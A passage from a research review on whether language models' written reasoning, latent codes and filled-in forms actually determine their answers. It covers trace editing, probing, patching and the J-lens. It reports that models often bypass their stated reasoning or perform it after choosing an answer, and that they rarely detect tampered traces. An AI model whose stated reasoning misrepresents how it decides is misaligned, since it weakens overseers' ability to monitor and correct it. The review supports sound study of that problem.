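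Su and colleagues cut traces into chunks of 16 text tokens and turned each chunk into one of 1,024 codes. They replaced a stretch of random length at the start of each training trace with codes, left the rest in words, and trained Llama models on the mixture. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9%, against 33.4% for a model trained on words alone. Averaged over three model sizes, traces were 17% shorter. When codes replaced the entire trace, the 8-billion-parameter model's average fell to 15.0%, so the part left in words seems to have been necessary for the higher score.

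One of 1,024 codes carries 10 bits, far too few to specify 16 arbitrary tokens. The decoder supplies the rest from what it has learned about typical traces, and it also receives the question. For a problem about the calories in an 8-ounce bottle, one code decoded to "To convert the number from in in a 8 ounces". Su and colleagues interpret this as the idea of proportional conversion, and present the decoder as an answer to safety concerns about opaque tokens. But the decoder could have taken the 8 ounces from the question. Decoding the same code with a different question would show how much of the text comes from the code.

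*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) builds its codebook from images of written traces. An encoder designed for reading documents compresses each image into at most 256 vectors. Each vector becomes one of 10,000 codes, and a decoder learns to recover the written trace from the codes. A language model then learns to write codes between the question and the answer. On grade-school word problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 63.3% with an average of 6.5 codes. The same model scored 81.2% with ordinary traces of about 127 tokens, and 26.2% with no trace.

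Their reinforcement learning also rewards codes that decode well. A separate model receives the question and the decoded text, and the reward goes up if that model answers correctly. This raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3%. But because the separate model can see the question, it may sometimes find the answer without help from the decoded text.

Some of the decoded traces are wrong even though the answers are right. In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and yields 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years pass before it earns money. The decoded text multiplies the cost of planting by the price of a lemon to get $135, then multiplies by 12, but the model gives the correct answer, 1. Chang and colleagues attribute such errors to noise in the reconstruction and say the codes capture the right logic. The example is equally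 consistent with the model getting its answer from the question and not from the codes.

### Does the decoded text show what a code does?

The decoder learned to reproduce the trace that the codes came from. The language model learned to write codes and then an answer, with the question in its context throughout. The supervised part of this training doesn't require the answer to depend on the content the decoder recovers.

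In *CALR* (October 2026), Wei, Jiang and colleagues tested this on the supervised version of the system, before reinforcement learning. Its normal accuracy was 0.53, and it stayed there when they swapped in codes from another problem or used the same codes for every problem. Accuracy was 0.52 with random codes and 0.51 with no codes. When they kept the codes but hid the question from the model as it answered, accuracy fell to 0.01. The codes still decoded to recognisable reasoning, but the model bypassed them and answered directly from the question.

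Wei, Jiang and colleagues blame the training objective, because a model that ignores its codes can score as well on it as one that uses them. They were promoting a rival method, and the full system may behave differently. Chang and colleagues found that stopping the fully trained model after four codes lowered its score by 12.4 points on average, which suggests that it does use them, although the interruption may have disrupted it in other ways. The problem also appears in systems that reason about images in continuous vectors. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in four such systems, replacing the vectors with at least one kind of uninformative substitute left accuracy roughly unchanged.

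### What a name adds

We can get a proposed name for a symbol from a decoder, a definition or a format. The name implies a prediction that we can test by editing the symbol, as with the 30 in (20 + 10) × 3. If a planning token stands for multiplication, replacing it with the token for addition should turn 30 × 3 into 30 + 3 and produce 33. Predictions based on definitions are usually less precise. Sastre and Rosá could predict whether their token would make hallucinations more or less common, but not by how much.

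If the decoded text in Chang and colleagues' system describes how the model reaches its answers, codes that decode to the working for another problem should lead to wrong answers. In the supervised version they didn't, so the text was a poor account of how that model reached its answers, however well it matched the original traces.

An unnamed code can't fail in this way, because nobody has proposed a reading of it. If replacing F with G in the abstract trace about the car changed the answer from 120 km to 90 km, that would show that the code affected the answer, but it wouldn't confirm or refute any reading of F.

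## Does the answer change when someone edits a symbol?

Researchers have tested how models respond to edits in carried digits, grading rubrics and long traces in ordinary language. The answer usually changes when the model needs the edited value and can't easily get it elsewhere, but it often stays the same when the question still leads to the old answer.

### Changing one number in a multiplication

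Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on two kinds of multi-step problem. One was long multiplication. The other was to find the largest total along any path through a grid of numbers from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. When trained to answer directly, the model began to struggle with multiplying three-digit numbers and failed completely on longer ones. When trained to write out the steps, it made almost no multiplication errors.

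Each line of a multiplication trace handles one digit, as in "3*7=21, digit 1, carry 2". Zhu and colleagues deleted the words and kept the values, reducing that line to "3*7 1 2". Models trained on these bare traces did about as well as models trained on the full ones, and sometimes better. Replacing each digit and its carry with a single vector also made almost no difference to multiplication, but it lowered accuracy on some grid problems, where the vectors had to hold larger numbers. So the model needed the trace only as a place to store the values.

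The researchers then edited the values. Each step of 8493 × 7 multiplies one digit by 7 and adds the previous carry. The last digit of the total goes into the result, and the rest becomes the next carry. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the digit and the carry, but its traces use them correctly.) The table shows what should happen when someone changes the first carry from 2 to 4.

| Step | Original | After the edit |
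|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21: write 1, carry 2 | write 1, carry 4 |
| 9 × 7 + carry | 63 + 2 = 65: write 5, carry 6 | 63 + 4 = 67: write 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 + carry | 28 + 6 = 34: write 4, carry 3 | 28 + 6 = 34: write 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 + carry | 56 + 3 = 59: write 59 | 56 + 3 = 59: write 59 |
| Result | 59451 | 59471 |

The model wrote 59471. It used the false carry even though 3 × 7, which gives the correct one, was still in the text.

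Zhu and colleagues made one such edit in each of 9,999 problems with two four-digit numbers. They deleted everything after the edited number, let the model write the rest, and compared its answer with the one the edited trace implied. The answers matched in 7,383 cases, or 74%.

The researchers classed 1,291 of the 2,616 failures as shortcut errors, which mostly occur when one of the numbers is 0 or 1. In one example, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. If this was the first carry, the next digit should become 5, because 6 × 1 + 9 = 15, and the product should become 8,057,000. The model changed the next digit but still gave the product as 7,967,000. Apparently it had learned that multiplying by 1 means copying the number, so it didn't use the digits it had just written. In most of the other failures, the model added the partial products incorrectly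 or gave a partial product that didn't match the digits already written.

Some of the successes were easy because the edit changed the final result at the end of the trace, and the model only had to copy that result.

Edits to the grid problems succeeded more often. They also show why researchers need to work out the expected answer before testing an edit. Suppose the first row of a grid begins 15, 5 and the second begins 41, 61. The best totals for these squares are 15 and 20 in the first row and 56 and 117 in the second. The last total is 61 plus the larger of 20 and 56. Changing the 56 to 58 should therefore turn 117 into 119, but changing the 20 to 25 should have no effect on it, because 56 is still larger. So even a model that relies fully on its trace will sometimes keep its answer after an edit.

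These results come from one small model, trained on the exact format that the researchers later edited, and on problems it couldn't solve directly. Most deployed models can much more easily reach an answer without using what they write.

### Forms with a fixed rule

In schema-guided reasoning, a model fills in a form, such as a rubric or a checklist, before it makes a decision. Developers like the method because a teacher who disagrees with one line of a rubric can change it and expect the grade to change accordingly. This works only if the form is a mediator, meaning that the input affects the answer through it.

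In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They chose four benchmarks where a fixed rule, C, turns each completed form into exactly one answer.

| Benchmark | Input | Form | Edit | Answer under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's chemistry answer | 6 to 8 true-or-false rubric items | Flip items | Number of true items |
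| AVeriTeC | A claim with evidence | Answers to yes-or-no questions | Flip answers | Supported or refuted |
| TabFact | A table and a statement | A query that checks the statement | Change a column or operator | True or false |
| CRUXEval | A short Python function and its input | The variables at each line | Change one value | The function's output |

The model first fills in the form and answers. If the form is right, the researchers introduce an error, which they call a counterfactual edit. If it is wrong, they replace it with the correct form. They then show the model the original prompt again, with the new form as the start of its reply, and the model writes only the answer.

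Two scores summarise the results. For problem i, let m(i) be the model's form and y(i) its answer, and let m\*(i) and y\*(i) be the form and answer after the edit. The brackets count 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ [ y(i) = C(m(i)) ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ [ y(i) = C(m(i)) and y\*(i) = C(m\*(i)) ]

F_ID is the share of problems where the model's answer agrees with its own form. F_Strong is the share where the answer agrees with the form both before and after the edit. Here are both scores for an invented class of five students and a four-item rubric, with each item worth one point.

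| Student | Items true | Grade | Items true after edit | New grade | Counts for F_ID | Counts for F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Cleo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| Eli | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |

F_ID is 4/5 = 0.8 and F_Strong is 2/5 = 0.4, a gap of 0.4. F_Strong includes the first answer because of cases like Dev's. The model gave him 2 both times, and the edited form happens to imply 2, so a model that had ignored the rubric would get credit if the score used only edited forms.

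In a real case from RiceChem, Qwen3 8B marked seven items true in a student's answer about silicon and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model gave a 6, as the method's supporters would hope. In a second case, the model marked four items true but gave a 6. After the researchers put in the correct form, which had two true items, it gave a 2. The paper presents the first grade in this case as consistent with its form, but under the counting rule it should have been 4, so the case fails F_ID even though the correction worked.

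### Consistent before the edit, stubborn after it

The average gap between the two scores was around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks and about 7 on TabFact. The table gives F_ID and then F_Strong for four of the models.

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.63, 0.52 | 0.72, 0.31 | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.30 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.47 | 0.66, 0.24 |
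| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.59 | 0.47, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.56 | 0.74, 0.16 |

A small gap may only reflect a low F_ID, since the gap can't be larger than F_ID. On TabFact, many models' answers disagreed with their own queries before any edit, and one small Llama model had no gap because it scored 0.00 on both measures. Dividing F_Strong by F_ID gives a fairer comparison because it shows what share of the initially consistent answers stayed consistent after the edit. For Qwen3 235B, that share is 84% on RiceChem and 85% on TabFact, but only 22% on CRUXEval.

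The largest model therefore followed its rubrics quite well and mostly ignored edits to its code traces. Size helped on RiceChem, where the grade is a count of rubric items and is hard to predict from the student's answer alone. Without a form, models got only 27% of those grades right on average. Size hurt on CRUXEval, where the gap among the Qwen models grew from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.58 for the largest, probably because models that are better at programming can work out the output from the code. Models can also answer AVeriTeC directly. They judged 82% of its claims correctly without any form, and the average gap there was among the largest.

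Somov and colleagues also found that introducing an error into a correct form changes the answer more reliably than correcting a wrong form. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and weakest on AVeriTeC. This is a problem for human oversight that relies on editing forms, because a teacher or doctor would normally be correcting errors.

### The routes that an edit leaves open

One CRUXEval example shows how an edit can fail to change a model's answer. A function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. The call passes in 3, so the correct trace has y = 4 and the answer is 8. The edited trace has y = 7, which implies 14. But the code and the 3 are still in the prompt, and a model that reads them again will answer 8.

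The model may not need to read them again. Because of the Transformer's mask, changing y does not change the activations at any earlier position. If the model worked out the 4 or the 8 while processing the code, attention can still retrieve that result when the model writes its answer. The same was true of the carry in 8493 × 7, but there the model had learned to take each carry from the trace.

A model may also have the answer before it writes any reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), a small audit of an agent built on GPT-4o, reversed the first step of the agent's reasoning. This rarely changed the agent's answers to science questions but usually changed its answers in mathematics.

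It isn't obvious that a model should follow every edit. The CRUXEval prompt asks for the value that the function returns, and the function actually returns 8, so a model that answers 8 follows the prompt but fails the test of whether its trace controls its answer. A low score on CRUXEval is therefore good evidence that the model has a bypass, but weaker evidence that its behaviour is wrong. The RiceChem prompt is clearer, because it states that the grade equals the number of items marked true.

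### When the model can keep writing

The models in these tests had to answer immediately after the edited form, and the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. Reasoning models normally keep writing, so they have a chance to detect a bad step and reject it.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how often they do. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that nine open reasoning models had all solved, cut each model's trace at one of five points, and altered it in one of seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase, and others added a false fact or a faulty step. The model then continued the trace eight times. With most models and most changes, at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Early changes did more damage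 than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often.

In one trace, the researchers inserted a made-up rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model's next words were "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and it returned to the equation in the problem. Such expressions of doubt became more common after most of the changes, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

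An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the model bypassed the altered step, or that it read the step and rejected it. If it rejected the step openly, a reader can still see what happened from the trace.

A changed answer can also mislead. Paraphrasing a trace kept its meaning but lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including those that introduced false statements. The paraphrases had removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style and checked their work less. Someone who looked only at whether the answer changed might conclude that the models were more sensitive to wording than to whether the statements were true.

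In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) try to distinguish open correction from silent correction. They used another model to write 7,186 plausible but flawed arguments for wrong answers, and placed each one at the start of a model's trace. An output passes their consistency test if its reasoning and answer support the same conclusion, or if it identifies the step being rejected and gives a reason. It fails if the conclusion changes without explanation. A model counts as faithful only if it is consistent with and without the inserted argument, and the argument changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. Twelve open reasoning models were unfaithful in 49.7% of cases, mostly because of inconsistency, and the rates were highest in mathematics and code.

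This test is strict because it requires the model's conclusion to change. A model that openly refutes the inserted argument and returns to its original conclusion passes on consistency but still counts as unfaithful under the formula. The 49.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often models silently ignore their reasoning.

Repetition in long traces creates another difficulty. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that four kinds of change to single steps, including deletion, had very similar effects. Its proposed explanation is that a model can recover the answer from the other steps even when the changed step was important. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may also write a deleted step again. Statements of a plan were especially likely to return, but removing them permanently had large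 effects.

Macar and colleagues also question edits that people write by hand, which had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks. They recommend having the model generate many continuations from the same point and comparing those that contain a given step with those that don't. Each version is then something the model might have written itself. But this method can test only steps that the model sometimes produces, so it wouldn't show how a model responds to an outside correction.

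A model might also behave differently because it noticed that someone had tampered with its trace. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces they gave to four large open models and asked the models which ones had changed. When warned that changes were possible, the models did only slightly better than chance, even when the second half of a trace was missing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a deletion or a paraphrase.

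This fits the recoveries that von Recum and colleagues saw, since a model can spot a false statement without suspecting that someone else wrote it. For now, detection probably doesn't spoil many editing tests. The strongest closed models could be different, but outside researchers can't easily check because, as Napa and colleagues note, the companies' interfaces don't let users supply the start of a trace. When Han and colleagues put altered reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

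### Making the answer follow the form

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make models follow an edited form. The simplest was to add an instruction to the prompt. In one version, they warned the model that someone might have altered the form and told it to trust the form over the rest of the input. In a stronger version, they called the form "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even when it contradicted common sense.

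The researchers describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, which is true of the two models they discuss most. With the stronger prompt, Qwen3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. Some larger models improved more in the full results. On AVeriTeC, Qwen3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75, so they may have ignored edits earlier partly because it was unclear which source to trust. The prompts did not help Qwen3 235B on CRUXEval, where its score went from 0.16 to 0.14. On AVeriTeC, that model's answers stopped matching even its own unedited forms, which suggests a problem other than ignoring edits.

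The second method was preference training. For each edited form, the researchers paired an answer that follows the edit, w, with one that sticks to the original, l. Training then reduces

−log σ( β [ log( p(w)/p(l) ) − log( p₀(w)/p₀(l) ) ] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the original model, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant, here 0.1. The quantity falls as the model comes to favour w over l more strongly than the original did.

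| Qwen3 8B | F_ID before | F_Strong before | F_ID after | F_Strong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CRUXEval | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The largest gain was on RiceChem, from 0.52 to 0.73, but most of it came from better agreement before any edit. Among answers that agreed with the original form, the share that also followed the edited form rose only from 83% to 85%. On AVeriTeC, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its answers almost always matched its own checklist, but it followed edits no better than before. Someone who checked only for that match would have thought the training had worked.

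The third method gives the last step to a tool. The model fills in the rubric, then calls the tool with a list of the rubric's entries, such as [True, False, True]. The tool applies C, and its output becomes the answer. After an edit, the test is whether the list matches the edited rubric. Across eight models and four benchmarks, most of the remaining gaps were below 0.03. The main exceptions were small models, such as Gemma 2 2B, which still had a gap of 0.26 on RiceChem. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the baseline gaps in this experiment differ from those in the main results. For Qwen3 8B on AVeriTeC, the baseline gap is 0.63 in this experiment and 0.41 in the main results.

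Somov and colleagues draw two conclusions from this that are hard to reconcile. They say that, in general, the original gaps arose mostly because models found C hard to compute internally, but that on CRUXEval capable models had been actively bypassing the trace. Adding the tool can't distinguish these explanations, because it removes both the calculation and the chance to answer directly from the input. A better test for RiceChem would be to show a model the edited rubric without the student's answer, because a right grade would then show that counting wasn't the problem.

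A model can also pass the tool test without basing a decision on the form, since it only has to copy a list from a few lines above. The final answer depends on the form because the developers built the system that way, just as a spreadsheet total depends on its cells. That dependence may be enough for a teacher who wants a corrected rubric to produce the corrected grade, but it is very weak evidence of whether the form reflects how the model judged the student's work.

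Accuracy fell on three of the benchmarks when answers had to follow the form. The average over all the models went from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, while RiceChem hardly changed. Badly written tool calls may explain part of the drop. We would also expect a drop if models had been filling in the forms incorrectly and then reaching the right answer some other way. With the tool, the answer has to follow the form, so errors in the form become errors in the answer. Developers who want editable forms may have to accept lower accuracy, at least until models fill in the forms better.

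### Which problems to count

The result of an editing test also depends on which problems are averaged. Some researchers include only problems that the model originally answered correctly, which seems sensible because edits to reasoning that had already gone wrong are hard to interpret. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) shows that this choice can change the score.

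Let R be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if it gives the right new answer after the edit. The average of A over the correctly answered problems is E[AR]/P(R = 1), where E means the average over all problems. Subtracting the average of A over every problem gives

gap = E[AR]/P(R = 1) − E[A] = Cov(A, R)/P(R = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, R), is positive if the model follows edits more often on problems it gets right than on problems it gets wrong. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any test of this kind.

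Their main experiment gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to GLM-5.3, a Chinese model.

| | Followed the edit | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The model followed 507 of 1,000 edits (50.7%) across all the problems, and 299 of 515 (58.1%) across those it answered correctly. Leaving out the wrong answers therefore raised the score by 7.4 points without any change in the model. It also raised the scores of three other models, by 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though only the 6.0-point increase was statistically significant on its own.

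Easy problems are easy in both versions, which explains part of the gap. On problems with one editable operation, GLM-5.3 got 75% of the originals right and followed 92% of the edits. On problems with seven, it got 42% of the originals right and followed 32% of the edits. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

Pan and Pan edited the problem, not the model's own trace. They replaced one step with a given value and had the model solve the new version from scratch. Their 50.7% therefore measures how well GLM-5.3 solves altered problems, and is only weak evidence of whether it relies on what it has written. The formula still applies to tests that do edit traces, but the gap could be in the opposite direction. On CRUXEval, a model that can work out the answer from the code is more likely to get the original right and also more likely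 to ignore the edit. Counting only correct answers there might make models look less faithful than they are.

They advise scoring every problem when the right answer after the edit is known, and otherwise reporting which problems were left out. Von Recum and colleagues tested recovery only on problems that all nine models could solve, so the high recovery rates may not hold for harder problems.

Selection may also explain why edits seem to disrupt answers more easily than they repair them. Somov and colleagues introduced errors only where a model had filled in the form correctly, and corrected the form only where the model had got it wrong. The corrections therefore fell on problems that were harder for the model, where it may also have been worse at applying C. Making both kinds of edit to the same problems would show how much of the difference comes from the direction of the edit.

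## How does reading and editing symbols differ from probing and patching activations?

When a model ignores an edited symbol, the edit can't show whether the model recomputed the result from the input or retrieved a finished one from its activations. Someone with access to the network can look for a stored result in the activations and try changing it.

### What a probe shows

To find out whether a model holds the value 30 partway through (20 + 10) × 3, a researcher could train a probe. This means running the model on thousands of similar sums, saving the activation h at one layer and one position each time, and labelling it with the correct total. Training then fits a matrix W and a vector b so that

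scores = Wh + b

gives the highest score to the right total. W has one row for each possible total. If the probe also works on new sums, a linear function can recover the total from the activation.

The network may not use what the probe finds. Suppose an activation contains the total twice, and later layers read only the first copy. A probe that reads the second copy would be right every time, but changing that copy would not affect the answer.

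The probe may also do part of the work itself. Suppose the activation holds x and y, and the model has not yet added them. A linear probe can give each possible total k the score

k·x + k·y − k²/2

which is highest when k = x + y. For 20 and 10, the scores of 29, 30 and 31 are 449.5, 450 and 449.5. The probe reports 30, but the addition took place in the probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall that probing research between 2016 and 2019 found a great deal of information in activations, and advise care about what its presence proves.

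### What patching shows

Patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves one activation from the first run and puts it in the corresponding place in the second. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If it still outputs "Rome", the information that mattered was somewhere else.

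For the sum, the researcher could run the model on (25 + 15) × 3, save an activation above the first equals sign, and insert it into the run on (20 + 10) × 3. If the model then writes 35, the activation probably carried only the 15, which the model added to the 20 from the second problem. If it writes 40, the activation carried either the total or both numbers. Even a successful patch can have several explanations, because an activation holds many things.

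A patch can also make the activations no longer match the text. The researcher could leave a written 30 in place and replace the activations at that token with ones computed from a 40. If the model then writes 120, its answer doesn't follow from the written 30. Editing the text can't produce this mismatch, because the network computes new activations from the edited token.

| | Written symbols | Probe | Patching |
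|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The trace to read it; control over the start of the model's reply to edit it | The activations, and so usually the weights | The same, plus the ability to overwrite activations during a run |
| Labelled data needed | None to read; a known expected answer to test an edit | Often thousands of examples for each property | Pairs of inputs with different known answers |
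| Who fixes the meaning | Ordinary usage or the designer of a format | The researcher, by choosing the labels | Nobody names the contents; the pair of inputs sets the contrast |
| What can be edited | Any written token | Nothing, unless the researcher adds an intervention | Any activation, usually to a value from another run |
| What a positive result establishes | The answer depends on the symbol in the expected way | The information is present in a form the probe can read | The activation can change the answer in that context |

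### When does a model work out a sub-answer?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues used both methods to test whether a model solves a problem before writing its steps, and reached different conclusions in two versions of the same project, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) and *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026). A typical problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. The model copies the equations, writes B = 5, substitutes it and writes A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of variable, layer and position, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing.

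The table gives the best accuracy of any probe for Qwen2.5-7B, first among positions in the question and then among positions in the trace.

| Version | B, question | B, trace | A, question | A, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 99.7% | 100% | 54.7% | 100% |
| Published 2026 | 50.5% | 100% | 17.9% | 100% |

The earlier version concluded that the model worked out B before it started writing. It also found that probes could read the value of an unnecessary variable, C, with 99.1% accuracy before the trace. It suggested that the model solved everything it could and discarded what it didn't need. The published version reports 43.7% accuracy for C instead, and suggests that the model skips unnecessary values.

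The published version kept every sum in the test data out of the training data, which probably explains much of the difference. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two digits give a single digit, so each would appear about 90 times in 10,000 problems. Without this separation, a probe could memorise that activations for 2 + 3 go with the label 5. But the lower figures don't prove the model hadn't computed B, because it might hold the value in a form that a linear probe can't read.

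The patching results are easier to reconcile. In the earlier version, the researchers replaced activations near the end of the question's equation for B with activations from a problem with a different B. The model's answer always changed to the other problem's answer when it wrote its own trace, but never changed when they forced it to keep the original trace. The patched activations therefore affected the answer only through what the model wrote. They may have carried the value of B, or just the digits needed to compute it.

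For the published version, the researchers held the text fixed and patched one equation and four layers at a time. Patches in the trace could change the final answer, while patches in the question had little effect. The patches that had an effect were mostly in the equation the model was completing or in the latest equation to state a value it needed. Because the trace repeats each equation from the question, the model always had a nearby copy to use. These results support interpreting the trace as working memory for this task, but the problems were artificial and the prompt showed the model exactly which steps to write.

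### Right answers from wrong traces

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched activations from a written trace into a run without one. They used GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them when it wrote out its steps and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 89.2% and 19.8%.

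For each problem, the researchers took the activation at a single token of the trace, inserted it at the last position of the answer-only prompt, in the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the trace and about half the layers. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. Llama's trace had ended in a wrong answer on about 203 problems. For all but six of these, at least one patch led to the right answer.

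These percentages are so high partly because the researchers tried so many patches. Patching 150 tokens at 16 layers gives 2,400 attempts. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The average success rates are more informative. Llama's were 19.6% in early layers and about 30% in later ones, well above its 8.7% without a patch. When the researchers replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer, so simply disturbing the model accounts for some of the successes.

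It is also unclear whether the activations contained the solution. Some patches made Llama write out a full solution despite the instruction not to, and 62.5% of these attempts were correct, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Activations from verbs worked more often than those from numbers in calculations (41.8% against 13.2%), and early tokens worked better than late ones. When Llama had enough room to write, patching a single layer and position near the start of the trace recovered up to 80% of the problems, close to its normal score with written steps. We would expect these results if many patches transferred a tendency to reason step by step, and Llama then solved the problem in its new trace. The study shows that activations from a wrong trace can lead to a right answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model already had that answer.

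### Answers that the text reaches late

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire compared activations and text in much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and in several smaller ones. The researchers stopped each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question in three ways: with a probe that read the activations, with a prompt that forced the model to answer at once, and with a second language model that read the text so far.

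On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers often identified the final choice from the start, well before the second model could infer it from the text. On one history question, the probe already predicted an answer with high confidence while the model was writing that it needed to "recall the term". Goodfire calls such reasoning performative, but doesn't mean that the model is deceptive. On GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions need more steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Smaller models relied more on their traces for the easier questions than larger models did.

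The best probes, which used attention to combine the activations at every position so far, averaged 87.98% accuracy on MMLU over all positions in the trace. Linear probes that read one position never exceeded 31.85%, where guessing would give 25%. A researcher who tried only the simpler probe might have concluded that the model hadn't chosen an answer yet.

The forced answers show that the model could act on the early information, but not that the rest of the trace was useless, since the model might have been checking a first guess. To measure what the rest added, Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved only 33% of the tokens, with no loss of accuracy.

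Kudo and colleagues' problems were more like the harder questions, because the model had to combine several steps. Both studies suggest that the text follows the computation more closely when the model cannot solve the problem without writing.

### Turning activations into words

A probe can find only the property its researcher chose. Several methods from 2026 instead translate an activation into words without a preset list of labels. The model never receives these words as input, so editing them doesn't affect it until someone converts the edit into a vector and adds it to the model's activations.

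In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. For layer ℓ of a network with L layers, the researchers compute

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, ℓ), with j ≥ i

over many positions and 1,000 prompts. The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position i would change the top-layer vector at position j. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the network's usual final steps gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

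Given the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote only 49. At the last position, the J-lens ranked 21 highest about 71% of the way through the network, then 42 a few layers later, and 49 only near the end. A trace would have shown these values as text, but here the model computed them all in one forward pass.

The researchers can also swap two words. Each word has a direction in activation space, and the swap exchanges the activation's coordinates along the two directions. If the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the activation stays the same. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps between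 number words worked poorly in another test, so the J-lens may be better at reading the 30 in our sum than at changing it.

A word in the readout may play no part in the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether it had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping in "French" changed the language it named, but when it continued the text, it still wrote in Spanish. The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. It broke lines at the right width with no number in the readout, though numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the line's length.

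*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, commissioned by Anthropic, reports that the paper's core claims also hold for Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends using it mainly to generate hypotheses.

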